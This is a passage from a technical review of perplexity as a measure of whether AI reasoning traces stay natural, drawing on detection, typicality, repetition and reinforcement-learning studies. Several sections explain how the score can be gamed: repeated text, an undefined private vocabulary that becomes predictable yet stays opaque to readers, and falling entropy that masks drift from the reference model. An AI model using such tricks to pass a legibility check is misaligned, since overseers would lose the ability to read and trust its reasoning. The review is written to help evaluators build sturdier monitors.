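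*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool for spotting machine text by its tendency to use words that a language model ranks as likely. The tool colors each word by its rank in the model's predictions, with green for the ten most likely words and purple for anything outside the top thousand. To test it, the researchers took 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine text came from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 with top-k sampling, and the *Washington Post*'s automatic reporting system. The human text came from children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. Words outside GPT-2's top 100 were 2.41 times as frequent in the human text. People also used unlikely words where the model was confident about the next word.

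The ranks separated human from machine text better than average probability did, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.71. AUROC, which detection studies often report, is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine passage as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for average probability also varied widely between test sets. Reducing a text to a single average seems to lose much of the information about the rare words that people use.

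However, readers barely notice the difference on their own. In the same study, 35 students judged whether texts were real or generated, and they were right 54 percent of the time without the colors and 72 percent with them. Text can therefore differ in surprisal enough for a detector to use and still read naturally.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, provide a cleaner test of the sampling effect. They had five models continue human texts from their first 30 tokens, and then used each model to score its own continuations against the human originals. With unaltered sampling, the mismatch for the machine text is therefore zero. The table gives the AUROC of average log-probability, which ranks texts in the same order as perplexity, reversed:

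| Type of text | Unaltered sampling | Top-k (k = 40) | Top-p (p = 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Stories | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Human text was usually less probable than machine text even under unaltered sampling, and both restrictions made the two easier to tell apart. The separation was weaker for larger models. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC fell from 0.91 for GPT-2 to 0.71 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The identity suggests that this could be because larger models predict human prose better and so have less mismatch with it, but the models also differ in other ways.

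When one model scores text from another, that text tends to have lower perplexity than human prose, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which model wrote it. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) includes a plain likelihood detector with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts. The detector caught 93 percent of the text from ChatGLM, 69 percent from ChatGPT and 12 percent from Claude.

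Training after pretraining also matters. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, report that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often judged text from base models to be human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They conclude that current detectors respond to artifacts of instruction tuning and local context rather than any fixed property of machine text. Those detectors don't simply threshold perplexity, so the result isn't direct evidence that instruction tuning lowers the score.

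### Comparing a text with what the context allows

A fixed perplexity threshold fails when the subject is strange. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysics" are easy to predict given the request, but a detector normally sees only the response, where the combination is very surprising. The open model Falcon gave the passage a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text, so a perplexity detector would have classified it as human.

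DetectGPT deals with this by comparing a passage to slightly altered versions of itself. A second model masks about 15 percent of the words, two at a time, and fills in the blanks. If $\tilde z$ is an altered version, the detector computes

$$d(z)=\log q(z)-\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(\tilde z)\right]$$

averaging over about 100 alterations. The altered versions keep the strange subject, so its effect on the score largely cancels. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so most alterations make it less probable. Human wording has no such relation to the model, so an alteration can move the probability either way. On news articles from GPT-NeoX, this raised the AUROC from 0.81 for the best earlier method to 0.95. Its drawback is the cost of scoring a hundred versions of every passage.

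Binoculars needs only two models and no altered versions. Let $q$ be the scoring model and $r$ a closely related model that uses the same tokens. The Binoculars score is

$$B(z)=\frac{-\sum_t \log q(z_t\mid z_{<t})}{-\sum_t\sum_v r(v\mid z_{<t})\log q(v\mid z_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The numerator is the surprisal of the tokens that the writer chose. The denominator is the surprisal that $q$ would have on average if $r$ had chosen the next token at each position. Hans and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B as $q$ and its base model as $r$.

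Suppose an odd passage averages 3 bits per token and its denominator averages 4, while a plain passage averages 1.5 bits for both. The odd passage has the higher perplexity but the lower ratio, 0.75 against 1, because its subject makes many continuations possible and the writer keeps choosing the more predictable ones. The capybara passage had a ratio of 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901 under which Hans and colleagues classify text as machine-written.

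This method detected over 90 percent of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays while wrongly flagging 0.01 percent of human texts. Telling ChatGPT to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by only 1 percentage point.

Human text averages a ratio of about 1. A long text sampled from $r$ with unaltered probabilities should also score about 1, because the numerator then matches the denominator on average. A ratio well below 1 therefore means the text is more predictable than an ordinary sample from the base model, so the ratio can fail to detect machine text that keeps the base model's full variety. Random strings of tokens averaged about 1.35. Human prose falls between overly predictable text and noise, so a good naturalness score would have to penalize both.

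The method has other weaknesses. The US Constitution, which language models have largely memorized, had a ratio of 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts in the study fell on the machine side of the threshold. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that detectors that compare two models become much less accurate on text written to instructions, and attributes this to a smaller difference between the two models' predictions.

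The simplest way to correct for an unusual subject is to give the reference model the problem along with the trace, since an evaluator usually has both. Dividing by expected surprisal could still help, because some passages are harder to predict than others whatever the problem is. But the ratio was designed to detect machine text, and every reasoning trace is machine text, so a low ratio is little evidence of whether a trace's prose has degraded.

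### Human writers with low scores

A human writer with a limited vocabulary can also produce text with low perplexity. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang et al. (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5 percent of the American ones. All seven mislabeled 18 of the TOEFL essays, and those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

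To test whether word choice was responsible, they asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The false-positive rate fell to 12 percent and perplexity rose. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays to resemble non-native writing, their false-positive rate rose to 57 percent and perplexity fell. The experiment is awkward because a machine had rewritten the TOEFL essays that the detectors now accepted as human, but it shows that vocabulary alone can move text across the threshold in either direction.

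Detectors caught all of ChatGPT's college application essays, but only 13 percent after ChatGPT rewrote them in "literary language", which raised their perplexity. This suggests that a plain style can make text look unnaturally predictable and an ornate one can make it look human. The plain style may well be better for someone who has to follow a long argument.

Liang and colleagues caution that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The bias may also depend on the detection method. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67 percent of a different set of essays by learners of English, with or without grammar corrections. However, correcting grammar doesn't necessarily expand a writer's vocabulary, so comparing the corrected and uncorrected essays doesn't test Liang and colleagues' explanation.

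### Detection in 2025 and 2026

The most accurate detectors no longer rely on a perplexity threshold. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram, a commercial detector, was the only tool tested that could keep false positives to at most 1 in 200 without losing accuracy. According to the University of Chicago's BFI brief on the study, which has the same title (2025), open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts from a standard benchmark.

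*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that the best closed general-purpose models now match specially trained detectors, with false-positive rates near zero on 9,687 English documents written by humans. Perplexity methods are still used as baselines that need little compute, and some are still improving. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) measures how perplexity changes when a text is shuffled, and reports a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, about a fifth of the rate for Binoculars.

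Even with these advances, a detector does not measure naturalness. A trained detector can learn phrases or punctuation patterns that a model often uses, and a trace could lose those patterns by becoming gibberish. Successful detection does show that even fluent machine text differs systematically from human prose, though not necessarily in average surprisal.

### Typical text and probable text

If natural text has a characteristic level of surprisal, text can be too predictable as well as too surprising. Meister and colleagues explain this with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The single most probable sequence of flips is all heads, but in a long run people expect only about 60 percent heads.

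If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, then over 100 flips the all-heads sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about $1.4\times10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads, so getting 60 heads in some order is far more probable than getting all heads. The all-heads sequence has an average surprisal of 0.74 bits per flip, while a sequence with 60 heads averages 0.97 bits, which equals the coin's entropy.

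The general result for independent draws has the forbidding name of the asymptotic equipartition property. As *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) describes it, the average surprisal of a long random sequence approaches the entropy of its source. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a sequence of length $N$ is typical if

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(z_1,\dots,z_N)-H(p)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

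where $H(p)$ is the entropy per symbol. With a long enough sequence, almost all the probability falls on typical sequences, however small the tolerance. The most probable sequence can lie outside the typical set, as all heads does for any tolerance below about 0.23 bits.

Language is more complicated than coin flips, because each word depends on the words before it and texts end. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that the formal result does not apply to standard neural language models. They instead hypothesize that people find text natural when its surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language, rather than well above or below it.

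### How people rate probable text

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how text quality varies with probability. GPT-2 continued short openings from its test data by exactly 30 tokens. Crowdworkers then rated 100 continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of probability, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings improved as the log-probability rose to about −58, then fell as it rose further. With natural logarithms, that peak is at a perplexity of about 7.

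Three continuations of an opening about a company's phone menu show both extremes of perplexity. One was a string of broken names, with a log-probability of −229, or a perplexity above 2,000. A sensible continuation had a log-probability of −86, or a perplexity of about 18. The third mostly copied the opening and had a log-probability of −23, or a perplexity of about 2. Repetition is the most common way for text to become too probable, and if lower perplexity always counted as better, the copy would rank first.

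Meister and colleagues tested typicality with stories and news summaries. For stories, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on human stories written from prompts, estimated the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 samples, and generated text by several methods. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7 for fluency and naturalness. The surprisal of the human originals and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated stories tended to have much lower surprisal. Text with surprisal within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings on average than text outside that range.

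This is good evidence that text can be too predictable, but we can learn little from it about the upper limit on surprisal. Fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts had surprisal above the range, because most generation methods favor probable text. The evidence that very surprising text reads badly comes mainly from studies such as that of Zhang and colleagues, where the least probable continuations were nonsense.

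The two studies also disagree somewhat about how probable the best text is. In a larger comparison with over 38,000 paired ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that unaltered sampling from GPT-2 produced the most varied but lowest-rated text. For one opening, 99.5 percent of these samples were less probable than the turning point at −58. If the best text had a surprisal equal to the model's entropy, the samples should have clustered near the turning point.

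One possible explanation is that GPT-2 gives too much total probability to odd continuations, which raises its entropy above that of good prose. Fine-tuning on human stories may have reduced this problem for Meister and colleagues, and their range was also wide enough to include many texts below the entropy. A model's entropy is therefore a doubtful estimate of the surprisal of natural text.

### A target band instead of a minimum

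These results suggest comparing a trace's score with a human range instead of treating lower as better. An evaluator could score human solutions to the same problems with the same reference model and flag any trace whose average surprisal falls well outside their range. The middle of the range would be $H(h)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,q)$, where $h$ is the human source. The KL term accounts for the reference model's mismatch with human prose, which a range around the model's own entropy would ignore.

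The lower edge would be an improvement because it could catch traces that have collapsed into stock phrases, but it is difficult to set. Zhang and colleagues discarded every continuation above a single probability cutoff, which removed almost no samples for some openings and nearly half for others. Reasoning problems probably vary at least as much, so each type of problem, and perhaps each problem, would need its own band. Suitable human text is also scarce. Published solutions leave out the false starts that fill a reasoning trace, so a trace could fall outside their range just because it includes them.

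A band also misses faults that cancel out in the average. In the coin example, 60 heads in a row followed by 40 tails has exactly the typical average surprisal, though nobody would take it for ordinary coin flipping. A trace that is half stock phrases and half gibberish could score like good prose. Scoring shorter passages separately would catch some of these cases, but scores for short passages vary more, so the bands would have to be wider.

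A stricter option is to test every token. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) calls a sequence locally typical if every token satisfies

$$\left|-\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t})-H(Z_t\mid z_{<t})\right|<\varepsilon$$

where $H(Z_t\mid z_{<t})$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. A token fails if it is much more or much less surprising than the context leads the model to expect. But people do use unlikely words where a model is confident, as Gehrmann and colleagues found, so a tight limit on every token would reject ordinary human prose.

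Even a well-placed band constrains only the sum of entropy and divergence. A policy could write with less variety than people and still score inside the band by diverging more from the reference model. An evaluator who has the policy's token probabilities, as developers do during training, can estimate its entropy and subtract it from the average surprisal to get the divergence. With the text alone, the band is better used to flag traces outside it for closer inspection than as a target, because a trace inside it may still be unnatural.

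## Why repetitive and self-copying text scores well

A reference model's parameters stay fixed while it scores a trace, but each prediction depends on all the text so far, so a phrase that has already appeared becomes more probable the next time. Repetition therefore lowers perplexity, whether or not it helps a reader follow the reasoning.

### How copying lowers surprisal

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect with the text "I love oranges. I love oranges." When the model predicts the first "oranges", its context is only "I love", which many words could follow. When it predicts the second, the context already contains "I love oranges", so the model can predict the word by copying it.

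One experiment used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, each repeated 100 times, and recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model assigned to each token. More than 90 percent of tokens were more probable the second time a sentence or string appeared than the first. The average probability rose with further repetitions before levelling off, and it rose faster for real sentences than for random strings.

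Larger models copy even more readily. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1, which reduced its surprisal from about 5 bits to nearly zero. In the models they tested, which had up to 65 billion parameters, repetition raised the probability of even random token strings from near zero to near 1.

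Repeating just two tokens can produce the effect. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of each random string the same across repetitions and replaced the others with new random tokens every time. When the two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference.

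Models learn to copy because copying usually improves their predictions. Yan and colleagues found that, in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) also found a strong correlation between repetition in training data and repetitive output. But models extend this pattern from words to whole sentences, and people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02 percent in their Wikipedia text.

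A little arithmetic shows how much this can change the score. Suppose a passage averages $s$ bits per token the first time and $c$ bits in each later copy. After $n$ occurrences,

$$\log_2\mathrm{PPL}=\frac{s+(n-1)c}{n}=c+\frac{s-c}{n}$$

If $s$ is 4 and $c$ is 0.1, the perplexity is 16 for the passage alone, 4.1 with one copy added, and 1.4 with nine copies added, even though the copies contain no new information for the reader.

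### Loops in generated text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made the problem well known in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages, and scored the results with the same model. They compared several ways of choosing tokens, including greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token, and beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. The last column gives the share of passages that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

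| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search (16 continuations) | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Top-k (k = 40), temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86 |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 6.88 | 0.78 |
| Top-p (p = 0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36 |
| Unaltered sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 |

Greedy search and beam search produced text with about an eighth of the perplexity of human prose. In one example, beam search began a plausible sentence about a scientific study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Loops explain only part of the difference, since beam search had far fewer of them than greedy search but almost the same perplexity. Bland wording probably accounts for some of it. Holtzman and colleagues note that wider beam searches tend to produce shorter passages, which leaves less room for a loop to develop.

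Holtzman and colleagues found that unaltered samples scored worse than human text, unlike in most of the *DetectGPT* comparisons. They attributed the worse scores to GPT-2 giving too much probability to odd continuations. They concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, which is the same idea as a target band.

Sampling makes it easier for a model to escape a repetition loop. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that during ordinary generation, repetition reinforced itself strongly under greedy search but less under random sampling. Sampled reasoning traces should therefore get stuck less often than the figure for greedy search suggests.

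A more recent study relied on perplexity anyway, and the measure failed. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) edited the internal activations of four language models to steer their writing toward topics such as yoga, coffee or snow. They wanted to know how strong the edits could be before the text became incoherent. Strong edits often made the text repetitive, as in "I was initially initially initially initially".

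Bhalla and colleagues used one Llama 3.1 model both to rate the coherence of each output and to calculate its perplexity. The model's ratings agreed well with those of human raters, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.94 depending on which model had written the text. Perplexity did not align with coherence, and they judged their perplexity results not meaningful. They suspect that repetition was the cause but did not test this separately. Since the same model produced both the ratings and the perplexities, the problem seems to be that average surprisal is a poor measure of coherence, rather than that the scoring model was too weak.

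### Adding repetition to good text

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding repetition to good text worsened its score. ("PLM" stands for pretrained language model.) They used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages, averaging 87 tokens, from high-quality Wikipedia articles. They then appended copies of each passage's last few tokens to imitate a model that gets stuck repeating itself.

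| Tokens repeated | Extra copies | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235 | 70.2 |
| Last 1 | 3 | 87.8 | 24.6 |
| Last 1 | 12 | 34.9 | 0.4 |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| Last 5 | 12 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Last 10 | 1 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0 |

Adding twelve extra copies of a passage's last ten tokens lowered the perplexity of every passage. If perplexity were a good measure of quality, it would have risen for nearly all of them.

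The means can mislead because a few passages had enormous perplexities. The standard deviation of the original scores was 3,546, more than eight times the mean. These outliers explain why repeating a single token lowered the mean even though 70 percent of passages scored worse. For example, a three-token passage with a perplexity of 50,000 would drop to about 4,000 if the extra token had a probability of one half, and a few such drops can outweigh many small rises.

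A single doubled word usually raises a text's perplexity, because nothing before it suggests that a repetition is coming. Once there are several copies, or the copied span is long enough to recognize after a token or two, the reference model predicts the rest of the repeated text with very little loss.

Repetition also makes a passage longer, and Wang and colleagues found that longer passages tend to have lower perplexity even without repetition. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, while scores were fairly stable above 100 tokens. In one example, a 17-token sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77.3 and the 10-token sentence after it had 187.9, but the two together had only 60.6. Length therefore contributes to the results in the table, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Copying the last ten tokens once lowered the perplexity of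 nearly 98 percent of passages, though it lengthened the average passage by only nine tokens because some had fewer than ten to copy.

The last experiment removed punctuation. Removing only the final punctuation mark raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280, although most readers would hardly notice the change, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. These means also have very large standard deviations, and the biggest changes were in short sentences, so a missing full stop at the end of a long trace would matter little. If a policy stopped using punctuation altogether, its score would probably get worse, and it should, because the text would be harder to read.

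### Repetition in reasoning traces

The same arithmetic applies to reasoning traces, even when the copying isn't a malfunction. Suppose a share $f$ of a trace is copied text at 0.1 bits per token, and the rest averages 3 bits per token. The average surprisal is then $3(1-f)+0.1f$ bits per token. Raising $f$ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the perplexity from 8 to 4.4.

A drop like that could offset serious damage elsewhere. If another fifth of the trace became near-gibberish with a perplexity of about 163, the overall score would only return to 8.

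Restated questions are a common source of copied text. If the reference model doesn't have the problem as context, only restatements after the first get low perplexity. Supplying the problem lowers the perplexity of the first one too, with the drawback that policies that quote the problem often gain a larger advantage.

Stock checking phrases such as "Wait, let me verify that" also become more predictable to the reference model as they recur in a trace. Ten of them may reflect ten useful checks or a policy that repeats them needlessly, and the phrases would have low surprisal in both cases.

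Some repetition deserves a good score. Xu and colleagues point out that names, set phrases and proverbs naturally recur in long documents, and treat copying these as a skill a model should keep. Using the same term for the same thing throughout an argument is also clearer than varying it for style.

### When a private vocabulary becomes predictable

A trace might also consistently use a word in a sense no reader knows. Suppose a policy starts writing "vantage" for "the case where $n$ is even" and never explains it. The first use might have a surprisal of 14 bits. If the next 19 uses average 2 bits each, the word averages 2.6 bits over the whole trace. The average is low because the reference model can predict where the word will occur from its earlier uses, even though a human reader still doesn't know what it means.

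People also adapt to new terms, so the fall in surprisal isn't always misleading. If the trace defines "vantage" when it first appears, a reader can follow the later uses, and a lower score is appropriate. Without a definition, the reader may come to expect the word without understanding it. Average surprisal doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

This is plausible given the experiments described above, in which Yan and colleagues showed that models learn arbitrary pairings of tokens from context, even when everything around the pairings changes. Meaningless text can also have low perplexity over a whole document. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, in order of frequency. Under GPT-2 Large, 1,024 tokens of its output had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real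 web pages. Shorter lists, which repeat sooner, scored between 4.73 and 7.14.

A private vocabulary in a reasoning trace may behave the same way, but this is an inference. These experiments repeated exact sequences or fixed pairs of tokens, whereas private terms would appear in different sentences each time, so their surprisal might fall less. Researchers could test this by taking traces with strange wording, recording the surprisal of each odd term at its first and later uses, and asking readers what the term means.

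### Reporting repetition beside perplexity

Researchers who study diffusion language models have run into this problem. These models refine all tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right, and calculating the exact probability they give to a text is usually impractical. Researchers therefore score the models' output with a fixed left-to-right model, usually GPT-2 Large, much as an evaluator would score a trace.

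Besides perplexity, *RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the percentage of repeated four-word sequences and the unigram entropy. Unigram entropy measures word variety as the entropy, in nats, of the token frequencies within a single text.

One model from Guo and colleagues, at the length it was trained for, produced text with a perplexity of 24.4, a unigram entropy of 5.15 and 4.4 percent repetition. At eight times that length, perplexity fell to 1.36, which on its own would look like a huge improvement, but entropy fell to 0.94 and repetition rose to 42.6 percent. Guo and colleagues flag any result with an entropy below 5 so that this kind of failure isn't mistaken for an improvement.

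Unigram entropy ignores word order, so meaningless text can easily score well on it. The 400-token list of Franca and Tong had an entropy of 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real web text. Another of their programs picks 512 common tokens at random and then copies the sequence once. Its output had a perplexity of 40.8 and an entropy of 5.20, both within the range of trained diffusion models. If the reference model predicted the copied half perfectly, the random half alone would have a perplexity of about 1,700.

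Counting repeated four-word sequences should catch both programs, since each produces long exact copies, but it would miss a private vocabulary that appears in new combinations. Franca and Tong recommend a wider set of measures, including ratings by language models and comparisons with a collection of real text. Three of the four models they used as judges ranked all the meaningless text below the output of every trained model.

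Repetition rate and word variety take so little compute that they can be reported for every reasoning trace, but a fixed cutoff would be a mistake. Entropy tends to rise with length. With Guo and colleagues' method, it rose from 5.20 to 6.21 in one model as the text grew from 1,024 to about 8,000 tokens. Mathematical traces also reuse the same symbols and terms for good reasons. Evaluators should therefore compare traces of similar length on similar problems.

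### Changing what the reference model scores

An evaluator can also leave the text intact and exclude the tokens of each later copy from the perplexity average. In the example with 30 percent copied text, this would bring the perplexity back from 4.4 to 8. Excluding the tokens is safer than deleting the copies, because the sentences on either side of a deletion may no longer fit together, which would add surprisal.

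Excluding copied text from the score requires a minimum length for a copy. If the minimum is too short, ordinary phrases are excluded too, and if it is too long, short loops remain. Exact matching also misses paraphrases such as "let me check this again" and "let me verify this once more". The evaluator also has to report how much text it removed, because otherwise a trace with one good paragraph and fifty copies of it would appear natural.

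Another fix is to divide the trace into segments and score each one given the problem but not the earlier trace. This prevents the reference model from copying from earlier segments, but the model can still copy within a segment. Guo and colleagues scored long texts in blocks of up to 1,024 tokens, and the collapsed text still had a perplexity of 1.36. To detect a loop, segments must be short enough to contain only a few repetitions of it.

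Short segments create a different problem because they remove context a reader would have. A sentence that begins "Substituting this into the second equation" is harder to predict without the equation, so good reasoning would also score worse.

Segment scores are more useful for finding private vocabulary when the evaluator compares them with ordinary ones. For a token $z_t$ in a segment that starts at position $m$, the difference is

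$$g_t=\log q(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})-\log q(z_t\mid x,z_m,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

A large positive value means the token is predictable only because of the earlier trace. Properly defined terms, names introduced earlier and copied sentences would also have large values, so the difference can't identify private vocabulary by itself. But a person could use it to make a short list of words, then check whether the trace explains them.

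Changing the reference model may also help. To stop models from getting stuck repeating themselves, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one on artificially repeated sentences, training it to give each further copy a lower probability than the last. This reduced loops without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A reference model trained this way should penalize consecutive copies of a sentence instead of rewarding them, but Xu and colleagues used the method to improve generation, not to score text. The training would probably do little about a private vocabulary, because it targets whole sentences and deliberately leaves the model free to reuse words.

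## What happens to the score during reinforcement learning

When training rewards only correct answers, a policy's traces usually become more predictable to the base model it started from. If that base model is also the reference model, the score will usually improve even though this training leaves the wording free to drift.

### A lower score after training

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ways to reason or makes it choose more reliably among those it already had. They first compared which problems the models could solve when given many attempts. The base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24) at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23.

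Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. They picked two AIME24 problems at random, drew 16 responses per problem from each model, and scored all 64 with the base model, giving it the problem as context. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues inferred that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses, and concluded that training had added no new reasoning paths.

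Two problems make a very small sample, but later work with a related model had similar results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to score responses to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Responses from a policy trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, clustered tightly at the highest likelihoods. The base model's responses came close to those likelihoods when a sampling method favored likely ones. A model can therefore reach a low score just by producing its likelier responses more often, without learning to write differently.

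Some researchers who want more varied reasoning treat a higher score as better. *SAGE* (2026) repeated the analysis on two AIME geometry problems, with 64 responses per model. Its training method is meant to preserve rare lines of reasoning, so the paper counted a larger share of high-perplexity responses as a success. An ordinary strategy written in broken prose could also have high perplexity under the base model.

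### The score over the course of training

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked perplexity throughout training. They trained with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At successive stages, they scored the policy's traces with the base model, using 16 sampled traces for each test problem. Perplexity fell as training went on.

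They also did the reverse, using the policy to score the base model's responses. The perplexity of those responses rose during training, whether or not they were correct, because the policy was concentrating on the base model's most likely responses and dropping many of the others. For example, Qwen2.5-Math originally solved some problems with Python code and others in ordinary language. By the end of training, it had almost stopped using code, even though code had been more accurate on one of the four benchmarks.

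Nguyen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the fact that the policy learns from its own attempts, so it gets more practice with responses it already favors. In a simple policy that chooses among a few complete responses, each response has a weight (a logit) that determines its probability. The average update to the weight of response $i$ is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Suppose that two correct responses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a wrong one has 0.3. The average reward is 0.7, so the weights change in proportion to 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the likelier correct response has gained and the other has lost slightly, although both earn the same reward.

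Early in training, the policy's favorite responses are also the base model's favorites, which would explain why the score falls.

### Unlikely steps in a long average

A response can have low perplexity even if the base model was unlikely to generate it, because perplexity reflects the average surprisal per token, while the response's probability depends on the total. Suppose the base model gives a 200-token trace an average surprisal of 0.9 nats, for a total of 180 nats and a perplexity of 2.46. The trained policy then writes the same trace but first restates the problem in 100 tokens, which average 0.05 nats because they are mostly copied. If the original 200 tokens are no easier to predict after the restatement, the total rises to 185 nats and the perplexity falls to 1.85. The score improves, although the base model is about 150 times less likely to generate the longer trace than the original.

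The average can also hide an unlikely step. Suppose the decisive idea in a 1,000-token trace takes 10 tokens at 5 nats each, and the other tokens average 0.4 nats. The perplexity is 1.56, compared with 1.49 if every token averaged 0.4 nats. But the base model would write those ten tokens at that point only about once in $5\times10^{21}$ attempts. It might express the same idea more often in other words, which the score for this wording doesn't measure.

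Evidence from real models suggests that a few tokens matter much more than the rest. *ReMiT* (2026) compared the probabilities that a base model and its trained version gave to the same text. Most tokens differed only modestly, but a small number were much more probable under the trained model. *ReMiT* attributes the trained model's better reasoning to these few tokens, which would contribute little to an average over the whole trace.

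The decisive choices may not be as unlikely as in the example, though. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) took a base model's responses to 60 AIME problems and marked the 10 percent of positions where the trained model's predictions diverged most from the base model's. The base model's confidence predicted these positions with an AUROC of up to 0.98. Training therefore seems to change mostly the choices where the base model's confidence was already low, and the trained model's preference may well be one of the base model's own alternatives. This favors the conclusion of Yue and colleagues, but the test covered only responses written by the base model.

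Repeated sampling shows more directly what a base model can do. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 42.5 percent to between 70.1 and 77.1 percent. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98.0 percent, slightly more than the trained models. Training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it had already solved occasionally. This result doesn't show whether the traces remain natural, because two models can solve the same problems in very different prose.

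### A better score from a policy that has moved away

Average surprisal is the policy's entropy plus its KL divergence from the reference model, so a large enough fall in entropy can hide a rise in divergence. Before training, the policy is the base model and the divergence is zero. Suppose that its entropy is 0.9 nats per token. Training then reduces the entropy to 0.3 and raises the divergence to 0.4:

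| Stage | Entropy (nats per token) | KL divergence (nats per token) | Average surprisal (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.46 |
| After training | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.01 |

The score improves by 18 percent even though the policy has moved away from the reference model. If the entropy stayed at 0.3, the divergence could reach 0.6 before the score returned to its starting value.

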